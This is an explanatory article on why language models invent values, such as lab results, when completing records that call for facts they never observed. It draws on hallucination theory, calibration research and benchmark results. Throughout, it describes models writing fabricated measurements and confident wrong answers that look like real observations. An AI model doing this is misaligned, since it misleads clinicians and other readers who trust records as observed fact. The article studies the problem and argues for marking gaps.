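# How language models should complete documents recording facts they cannot know

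## What it means to complete a record without having seen the facts

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. People use these models to draft and finish documents, including records such as laboratory results, examination findings, police reports and the minutes of a vote. Readers take a record as a report of what someone observed or did. A model that fills in a missing line has usually not observed what the line reports, but it can still write an entry of the right kind, in the right place, with the right units.

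A hospital discharge summary, which tells the patient's own doctor what happened in hospital, makes a convenient example. Suppose a model receives this one, which breaks off before the last value:

> **Discharge summary.** Woman, 71. Admission with three days of vomiting.
> Potassium on admission: 2.9 mmol/L (low).
> Treatment: intravenous fluids, oral potassium. Furosemide restarted on day 3.
> Home on day 4. Family doctor to repeat blood tests in one week.
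> Sodium on discharge: 138 mmol/L
> Potassium on discharge:

Here are four ways to go on:

- "4.1 mmol/L"
- "probably within the normal range"
- "[result not available]"
- a question to the clinician, such as "I can't find a potassium result from the day of discharge. Do you have one?"

Which of them is best depends on how much harm a wrong number would do compared with a missing one. In this summary, a wrong number could do a lot of harm. The woman came in with low potassium and went home on furosemide, which lowers it further, so her family doctor may well look for this line first.

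Other software may act on the line too. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) contains 300 test tasks for models that work inside hospital record systems. In one, the model looks up a patient's latest potassium and, if it is below a threshold, orders 10 mEq of replacement by mouth for every 0.1 mmol/L it falls short of the goal of 3.5. If the threshold is also 3.5, a true value of 3.1 leads to an order for 40 mEq. If the record held an invented 4.1 instead, the model would order nothing, and nobody would have a reason to check.

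US courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning statements from outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what they assert. *Rule 803. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* (2018), in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception for records of routine activity if, among other conditions, the record or the information in it came from "someone with knowledge". A model that fills in a laboratory figure without the printout has nobody's knowledge to pass on, unlike a nurse who copies the figure from it.

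### Where the value could come from

Suppose the form also had a line at the bottom for the admission potassium. The model could copy 2.9 from higher up, because that value is in its input, the text it receives with the request.

The capital of Australia is not in the summary, but it appears in many documents, so the model might have learned it in training. Values that a model can work out belong in the same category. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes asking GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of two. It answered 6, but the digit is 5. More training or a pocket calculator would fix this error.

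The discharge potassium was measured in a blood sample taken from one patient on one morning. The result isn't in the summary, and it isn't in the training data unless the hospital's files were included. The rest of the summary narrows the possible values but doesn't determine which is correct. An *unobserved value* is a detail like this one, which the record calls for but which nobody could find in the input or the training data, or infer from them.

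A model may be able to look up a value it has not seen. In the test system that Jiang and colleagues built, a model can search about 785,000 entries for 100 patients, and the software adds each response to the model's input. Once a response includes the potassium result, the model can complete the last line of the summary by copying it, which is no harder than copying the admission value.

A model with access to a chart still has to look up the facts. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 long tasks adapted from real consultations between doctors. A task took 27 tool calls on average, some to search the chart and others to place orders or write up the case. The model sees only the parts of the chart it retrieves, so a result it hasn't retrieved is as unobserved for it as one nobody ever measured. About 12% of the graded steps that the 12 tested models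 failed were failures to find the data. In a closer look at two of the strongest models, the main retrieval fault was never fetching the data. Models with access to a chart can also contradict it. One of the two, Claude Opus 4.6, described a patient as not taking a certain type of stomach-acid drug when the chart listed one.

Making a model larger does not give it facts it has not seen. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) offers an analogy from image recognition. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is trained on enough correctly labeled photos. If the photos are labeled with each pet's birthday instead, the program will always make errors, however advanced it is, because birthdays are essentially random.

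The discharge summary is an easier case than the pet photo, because the course of an illness gives some information about potassium. A better model could make better use of that information, and might centre its estimate on 3.8, for example, because of the furosemide. A range of values would still be plausible, and the correct one can only be determined from the blood sample.

### What kind of uncertainty this is

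Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with a coin flip and a Swahili word in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is variation that remains however much the predictor learns. For example, nobody can do better than even odds on a fair coin. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the kind that more knowledge would remove. Someone who knows no Swahili may also be at even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but they could look it up in a dictionary and learn that it means head.

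The potassium line resembles both the coin and the dictionary. Patients with near-identical summaries go home with different potassium levels, and another million summaries wouldn't help predict them, so for a model that has only the text the variation looks like the coin's. But the laboratory has the result, and someone could learn it by checking once, as with the dictionary.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is not absolute, because it depends on what information the predictor gets. In their example, two groups of data points overlap when the learner has one measurement per case and separate cleanly when it has two. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives a practical rule: collecting more cases reduces epistemic uncertainty, and measuring more about each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty. Another million summaries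 would add more cases, while the laboratory result would add a measurement of this case.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the trouble lies in the usual definitions. Take a hidden fact J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every training example comes from a region where the labels are coin flips that have nothing to do with J. The query comes from a different region, where the correct answer, Y\*, simply equals J. A learner with a million examples then knows no more about J than a learner with none. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between J and Y\* given the training data, which is the amount that learning J would tell the learner about the answer. With Dₙ for a set of n training examples, Young shows that

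I(J; Y\* | Dₙ) = log 2, for every n.

That is one bit, and more training data never reduces it, although a single observation from the query's own region would reveal J and bring it to zero. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is by the textbook definition, which limits epistemic uncertainty to the part that more training data removes.

Young resolves this by specifying which data would reduce the uncertainty. More of the same data can reduce some epistemic uncertainty, but some can be reduced only by data from a different source, and Young calls this second kind mechanism-reducible. Uncertainty about the discharge potassium is mostly mechanism-reducible, because the training text contains almost no information about the laboratory's number, J, and the chart lookup is the only observation from another source.

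Real data are less tidy than the construction, and Young addresses part of this difference. If a share η of the training examples came from the informative region, the uncertainty would eventually fall, but a learner would need on the order of 1/η examples before it fell noticeably. For one patient's blood on one morning, η is zero or close to it.

### The same words as a prediction and as a report

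A language model produces "4.1 mmol/L" by the same process it uses to finish any other sentence. As Shorinwa and colleagues describe it, the software splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The program picks a token, for instance the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Discharge summaries commonly follow "Potassium on discharge:" with a number and a unit, so a model whose training data includes such documents is likely to do the same.

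*A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, divides model training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text using a very large collection of documents. A model with only this training is called a *base model*. Fine-tuning then trains it to be a helpful assistant that follows instructions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, describes a base model as approximating the distribution of its training text. On that view, "4.1 mmol/L" is a sample of how a document like this might continue, and a second run might give 3.9. Neither number is a claim about the woman in the summary, and a researcher who studies base models wouldn't read either as one.

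The usual test of such predictions is *calibration*, which measures whether their probabilities match how often they come true. Kalai and colleagues explain it with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. A forecaster can be calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

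A calibrated model can therefore fill charts with wrong numbers. Suppose a base model gives "4.1" a probability of 8% after summaries like this one, and 4.1 is the true value in 8% of them. The probability is calibrated, but if the software writes "4.1" each time, 92% of the entries are wrong.

The reader never sees the 8%. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard interface to a language model exports only the final text. The chart shows "4.1 mmol/L" in the same type as the sodium result above it, which somebody did measure. The family doctor reasonably reads both as measurements, because that is how people read a chart.

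A lecturer who wants a made-up summary for medical students can use "4.1 mmol/L" in the potassium line. Kalai and colleagues allow for this when they say that training after the base stage should produce a model that doesn't output confident falsehoods "except when appropriate", and they give fiction as the example. An assistant given the potassium line therefore has to consider whether the reader will take the value as real or invented, which a base model's training never covered.

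### Invented values, right or wrong

People commonly call this failure *hallucination*, but they use the word in two ways. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements. Kalai and colleagues note another common definition, which is any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The broad sense combines the two and covers any plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources.

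For records, a narrower term than "hallucination" is more useful. A *fabrication* is a specific value that a document presents as observed when nothing available to the model supports it, whether or not the value is correct. Suppose the laboratory's system later shows that the woman's potassium really was 4.1. The model didn't hallucinate by OpenAI's definition, but it did fabricate, because the family doctor would take the number for a measurement and the model had none. The treatment in the summary gives some support for "higher than on admission", but none for the digit after the decimal point. The next patient with much the same summary might have been discharged with a potassium of 3.1, and the same model could easily have written 4.1 for her too.

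The doctor can't tell correct guesses from wrong ones without going back to the laboratory, and the entry was there to save that trip. That is a problem even though this guess was correct and may have harmed nobody.

Other researchers also define the fault by missing support. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation", or fabrication, for an answer that a model gives without enough knowledge behind it. The sign of this is that repeated runs give contradictory answers. If ten runs on the potassium line give six different numbers, one of them may be right, but the model still had no basis for choosing it. *PhantomFill* (2026) applies the same idea in a test whose inputs contain no answer, so every concrete value a model supplies is a fabrication, whether or not it happens to be true. One example is a word-for-word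 quotation from a phone call that no one transcribed.

The remaining three completions avoid fabrication in different ways. "Probably within the normal range" is a *hedge*, an estimate marked as an estimate. It's a weak one, because "probably" could mean 55% or 95%, and a reader might think the writer had glimpsed a result. Something like "no result seen; estimate from treatment 3.4 to 4.4" would be better, since it gives a range and the basis for it.

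The question to the clinician and the bracketed note are both *abstentions*, because neither supplies a value. The question appears only in the chat window, so if the clinician files the draft without answering it, the chart has an empty line that could mean nobody did the test, nobody copied the result or somebody forgot. The note "[result not available]" is a *marked gap*, an abstention written in the document itself, so it stays with the summary wherever the summary is sent.

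A number can also mark a gap. In another of the tasks from Jiang and colleagues, the model must report a patient's latest magnesium level as a single number, or as -1 if there is no measurement from the last 24 hours. A real concentration can't be negative, so a program that checks for -1 can always distinguish it from a result. Without that check, the program will average the -1 in with the real measurements.

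## Why learning to predict records teaches a model to invent values

A base model learns how discharge summaries go by predicting ones that somebody has already finished. Suppose its training data include another patient's summary, with the line "Potassium on discharge: 3.9 mmol/L". The doctor who wrote that line had the laboratory's result. The training software gives the model the text up to the colon, and the model computes a probability for each possible continuation. Say it gives 8% to "3.9", 3% to "[result not available]" and most of the rest to other values. (A real model would predict the number over several tokens, which makes no difference here.)

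The software then computes the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicted what the doctor wrote. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text, here −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. A probability of 16% would have given a loss of about 1.8. The software adjusts the model slightly to make "3.9" more probable after text like this, then moves on to the next passage. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, the other continuations, including the marked gap, lose what "3.9" gains. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the model had any way of knowing the value.

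Over many summaries, a model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 3% of doctors left a marked gap on this line, the model should give a gap a probability of 3% and a number 97%. Counting only whether the line holds a number or a gap, its average loss would then be 0.13, compared with 2.24 for a more cautious model that gave a gap 90%. But the doctors left gaps only when they had no result, which was seldom, and the model never has one. Because it has learned to match how often they left gaps, it leaves one about as often as they did and otherwise invents a number.

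Kalai and Vempala (2024) similarly remark in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model is unlikely to break off with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if the training data contain no such retractions.

### From judging text to writing it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) work out mathematically how often a model like this must be wrong, at least under simplifying assumptions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, they do this by comparing the task of writing valid text with the task of judging whether a given text is valid.

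They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and set up a test called "is it valid?". Half the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training data. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 then holds for any language model, provided that the training data contain no errors:

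error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model writes is an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training data.

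The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above the threshold, the mistakes are errors that the model wrongly accepts as valid. The model writes each one with probability greater than 1/|E|, but each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so these errors add at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in judging. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model rejects. If these make up 30% of the training data, a calibrated model also writes below-threshold texts about 30% of the time. Most of those must be errors, because there are only |V| valid texts and the model writes each with probability at most 1/|E|.

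Suppose a person's birthday is not in the training data, and a model always answers, spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so all of them are classified as errors. This is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The valid answers are the true date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

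Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so the model labels most misspellings correctly and the bound is close to zero. In practice, models rarely misspell words.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues also prove a bound for whole collections of facts like birthdays, which they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random from the possible ones, and the answer to one question gives no clue to any other. Authors in the training data either give the correct answer or abstain. The *singleton rate* is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Theorem 3 states that for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

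error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question.

The idea comes from Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unlisted species is about 20%. In the same way, the number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many don't appear at all. The model's errors come from these missing birthdays, not from the ones it saw once, which it may well have memorized.

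In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, so a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the correction terms, 2/|E| and the sample-size term, each subtract roughly half a percentage point, which leaves a minimum error rate of 19% for a calibrated model. With only a million examples, the sample-size term alone would subtract 12 points.

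The theorem also has an upper bound, which shows that some calibrated model errs slightly less than 20% of the time. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes that model, which memorizes every answer in its training data. On any other question, it abstains at exactly the rate found in that data and otherwise picks an answer at random. It is perfectly calibrated, yet it makes up every date it gives for a person it has not seen.

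Kalai and Vempala first derived the bound, in a setting without prompts or abstentions. They also argue that many items can appear only once even in a data set as large as the web, because developers remove duplicates and because, in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear once stays constant as the collection grows. Their examples include public meeting notes, which are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues also cite town meeting notes, along with obituaries. They report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

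Country capitals are at the other extreme. They appear so often that their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Authors and publishers also repeat book and article references widely, but language models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### How well this fits a laboratory value

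For a new patient's record, 20% is much too low. The model has seen most of the birthdays in the example, but training data collected before an admission does not contain the potassium result from the end of it, so the share of unseen facts is 100%. Training cannot depend on answers missing from the data, so one step in the proof of Theorem 3 treats them as if they were chosen at random after training ended. This describes the potassium result almost literally, because the hospital took the woman's blood after training ended.

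The assumption that all answers are equally likely fits less well, because laboratory values cluster. The proof of Theorem 3 needs this assumption to show that a model can do no better than a coin flip when judging an unseen answer. A model that has learned from many summaries can do better on potassium by accepting values near 4 and rejecting values near 7. Theorem 3 as stated therefore does not cover the potassium line, but Theorem 1 still applies because it makes no assumption about how the answers are distributed.

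How much the clustering of values helps a model guess correctly depends on the line it is filling in. Suppose potassium in similar patients follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L. A model that always writes the most common value, to one decimal place, is then right about 8% of the time, and one that samples from the curve is right about 6% of the time, which is not much better than guessing a birthday.

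Suppose that 95% of patients have normal heart sounds. A model that always writes "normal" after "Heart sounds:" is wrong for only 5% of them, but all of its entries are fabrications, including the 95% that happen to be true, because it has examined none of the patients. The theorems cover only false statements, so for a line like this they greatly understate how much the model is making up.

Kalai and Vempala's original bound holds even with some clustering, as long as no unseen fact is too much more probable than the average one. But its simplest version subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to possible false ones. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, this subtracts 0.82 from a bound that can be at most 1. For potassium, with a few dozen plausible values, it subtracts more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out. The bound works for longer statements that combine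 many details, such as who ate what, when, where and why, because the number of false combinations grows exponentially with the number of details.

Missing facts are only one source of hallucination. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, searched training data for the origin of errors made by 14 models, most of them now old. When models gave a US senator the wrong college, the correct one was often in the data. When they imported software packages that didn't exist, the false names were often in the data too. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two similar scientists matched a description, where one detail ruled out the wrong candidate. For instance, a model might pick Einstein over Fermi even though the description says the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Error rates in one version of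 the test ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model configurations, and models made many of the errors even though they could answer correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone.

Better recall or better reasoning could fix errors like these without any new information, which is not true of the potassium line.

### Why a good predictor errs here and an assistant need not

A model can avoid errors despite the bound if δ is large. For example, a model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors, even though every answer in its training data is a date. But it puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs in the data, so δ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero. Any base model that avoids errors on unseen facts has to depart from its training distribution like this, because the training data includes statements of such facts.

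Pretraining tends to reduce the departure. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of the slope of the loss as one scales the probabilities of all above-threshold texts up or down together. If δ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not yet minimized it. This is true of the cautious model that leaves a gap on 90% of potassium lines, and further training on the same summaries would move that rate back towards 3%.

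Hallucination is still not inevitable in an assistant. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives a simple counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Training after the base stage can move a language model in that direction, with some loss of calibration. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 show that the base model's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, and that they were noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. Vempala, in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, said that such training could in principle eliminate hallucination, although most current evaluations reward guessing.

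In this argument, "calibrated" describes only how well the model's probabilities match what people write. An assistant that writes "[result not available]" on every potassium line for which it has no result is a badly calibrated predictor of what doctors write, though it could still be perfectly calibrated about its own chances of being right.

### Imitating an author who knew more

Error rates don't explain why an invented value comes with no sign of doubt. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, offers an explanation based on what the human author knew. Behavior cloning means training a model to reproduce what people did in recorded examples, and predicting finished documents is a case of it. Let *h* be something that the author observed and the model did not, such as the laboratory result. The probability of a text *x* is then

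P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

To get the probability of a text, we multiply the probability of each possible result by the probability that a doctor who saw it would write that text, then add up the products. Sampling a text from this distribution is equivalent to picking a result at random, according to its probability, and then writing what a doctor who saw it would write. Doctors who have seen a result of 4.1 write "4.1 mmol/L" without "probably", so the model does too.

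A well-informed person also asks few questions, and a model that imitates this person asks equally few, even if it knows much less. Giving the model all the information the author had would solve the problem in theory, but Gao worries that somebody will forget an item and the model will fill it in at random without indicating that it did.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyze how a guess of this kind affects the text that follows it. In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

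Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 with a probability of one half, which is reasonable. But it then predicts with certainty that box 1 contains the prize, because in its data that was always so when box 1 was opened. The correct probability is still one half. The expert's choice depended on the location of the prize and was therefore evidence about it, whereas the model's choice was a coin flip. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. The remedy in their mathematics is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves beliefs about the hidden fact unchanged:

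P(prize in box 1 | do(a)) = P(prize in box 1) = 1/2

In the discharge summary, the laboratory result corresponds to the location of the prize. Once the model has written "4.1 mmol/L", the most likely continuation is what doctors write after measuring 4.1, perhaps "low potassium resolved" with no mention of an early recheck. The invented number leads to an invented conclusion and a change of plan. Because all three are consistent, a reader who checks the summary for consistency will find nothing wrong.

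If the model sees where the prize is before it chooses, the problem disappears, because the model makes the same prediction whether it treats the choice as evidence or as an intervention. Similarly, when completing a record, the model should look up the result before it writes the line, because a result looked up afterwards has to outweigh everything the model has already written based on its guess.

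### Fine-tuning on answers the model does not have

In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar argument to fine-tuning. His example, as reported by The Decoder, was a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to state what it knows; otherwise, it teaches the model to answer without knowing. The answer is correct in both cases, and the person who wrote it usually doesn't know which lesson the model will learn.

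Goldberg (2023) considers fine-tuning a model on an answer when the model lacks the relevant fact. The model might memorize that question and its answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it might learn something that applies to other questions, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, but here that means learning to make up answers. Goldberg adds that training one model on another's answers has the same flaw, because the two models have learned different facts.

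A finished record used for fine-tuning can contain dozens of facts the model cannot know. If the prompt describes an admission and the target text is the doctor's summary, every measurement that appears only in the summary trains the model to supply a value it was never given.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a Google model now several generations old. They asked the model each factual question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts and measured each copy's accuracy on other questions.

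The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. They did little harm until it had learned them, and then the harm grew steadily. In a linear formula that fitted the results well, accuracy started at 36.9%, rose by up to 7.3 points as the model learned known examples and fell by up to 8.3 points as it learned unknown ones. The harm was clearest in a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts. When the researchers stopped training at the best moment, it correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right, but after 50 passes through the data it answered only 55.8% of them correctly. The damage also spread between subjects, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

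Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the training answers that the model didn't know with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, and longer training did not lower that accuracy. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43% right. The replacement therefore reduced correct answers from 43% to about 37% of all questions, and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%. That may be a good trade in a medical record but a poor one in a quiz.

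This study tested one model on short trivia questions and used wrong answers as a proxy for hallucinations. Other groups soon reported compatible results, and Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models already knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticizes the earlier experiments for mixing several kinds of knowledge in one training set, and separates the kinds. It also cites two findings that help explain the effect. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable in unrelated contexts too. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model gets a question it cannot answer, it imitates the responses in its fine-tuning data to questions whose answers it did not know.

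The result from Kang and colleagues suggests that a model fine-tuned on notes with a number on every line will probably write a number even when it doesn't know the value. If the notes instead had a marked gap wherever the model lacked the value, the model should learn to imitate that and mark a gap too.

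## What a model's uncertainty reveals about a missing value

Before a model can mark a gap, something has to detect that the value is missing, and the obvious signal to check is the model's own uncertainty. The family doctor never sees the 8% probability the model gave "4.1 mmol/L", but the software that runs the model can read it, and researchers have built many detectors that use such probabilities. They tested most of them on questions with published answers. Patient charts are harder because some of what a model invents there looks uncertain in a harmless way, and some doesn't look uncertain at all.

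### Three kinds of calibration

People who call a language model calibrated may be referring to its next-word probabilities, the chance that its answers are right, or the confidence it states in words. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another.

Pretraining produces next-word calibration. Researchers check it as they would check a weather forecaster, using the model's predictions on text it hasn't seen. A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, which averages the mismatches:

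ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |confidenceₖ − frequencyₖ|

Here k is a group of predictions with similar probabilities, nₖ is the size of the group and N is the total number of predictions. Confidence is the average probability the model gave to the group, and frequency is the share that came true. The miscalibration term δ in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues is a similar but coarser measure that uses one threshold instead of many groups.

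A model can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so the probability of any one wording understates its confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore drew many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated on open-ended questions, although nobody had trained them for that. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering.

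*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) measured uncertainty another way, by showing a model one of its own answers, asking whether it was true, and reading off the probability of "True". The paper also found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that flattening all its probabilities by one fixed setting mostly corrected this. So assistant training can distort the probabilities while leaving much of the information behind them intact.

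To measure stated confidence, researchers ask the model to write a percentage next to its answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. The leading models of early 2025 got fewer than 15% of the answers right, and their calibration errors were above 70%. The organizers had kept only questions that earlier models failed, which makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary questions.

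An exchange in the survey by Shorinwa and colleagues shows how unreliable a model's stated confidence can be. They asked GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who probably doesn't exist, and it named a nonexistent book. When they asked how confident it was, it apologized and confidently named a different book, which is by someone else.

Still, an assistant's stated percentage can be more useful than its token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the stated percentages were usually better calibrated, often with about half the error. Some newer training methods directly reward accurate stated confidence.

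A model calibrated in all three ways would, if asked, give 4.1 a probability of about 8%, which would be low enough to keep it out of the chart. But the model would also correctly give normal heart sounds a probability of 95%, even though nobody had listened to the patient's heart.

### Answering beyond what the model knows

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures what models do when they don't know something. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no documents or search tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

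The test's best-known figure is easy to misread. Its hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

so the questions that the model answered correctly don't count at all. In September 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Out of every 1,000 questions, this model answered 672 correctly. Of the other 328, it got 238 wrong and about 24 partly right, and it declined 66. The rate is 238 out of 328. But the model gave 934 answers in all, so only about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

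The last column of this table gives wrong answers as a share of all the questions, which follows from the other two columns.

| Model and date | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |

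Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions. But as a share of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, Fable's rate of wrong answers was nearly three times Haiku's, because Haiku knew much less and abstained far more often. This rate can even rise when a model improves. If a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and declines another 20, its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, it still makes 20 errors, but out of 30 questions instead of 40, and the rate rises to 67%.

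In October 2026 the company moved to a version with 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy. On that version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. A low rate doesn't require knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with 67. Those two figures imply wrong answers to about 12% of all questions and a hallucination rate of about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding), so the most accurate model still gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

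A model can lower its hallucination rate without giving up answers it knows. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 51% on the older version of the test, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy is 4 points higher. OpenAI's launch post gave Astra a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% a few hours later (Fortune, 2026). The 51% and 2% figures must come from different questions, different denominators or both, so each is hard to interpret without its definition.

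For someone filling in charts, the rate on AA-Omniscience is the more relevant figure, because every unobserved value is something the model cannot know. The rate may still be too optimistic, because the test includes an instruction that abstaining is better than a wrong answer, and a half-finished discharge summary does not.

### Missing facts and free choices

A model may be uncertain about the next word because it lacks a fact or because there are several good ways to go on. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart automatically in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. In their example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

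They had no list saying which uncertain words were which, so they used a larger model to make one. Their measure of uncertainty was entropy,

H = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and 3 bits when it divides it evenly among eight. Ahdritz and colleagues took Wikipedia articles that people had created after the models' training data ended, and ran them through a small model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, and through larger versions of it. They picked out the places where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. If the larger model's entropy there was close to zero, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, on the grounds that a better-informed model knew what came next. If the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one, they labeled the uncertainty aleatoric.

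The researchers then tried to predict these labels from the small model alone. They trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, here from its middle layers. They balanced the two labels, and also the words that came just before, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning, for example, that almost anything can follow a full stop.

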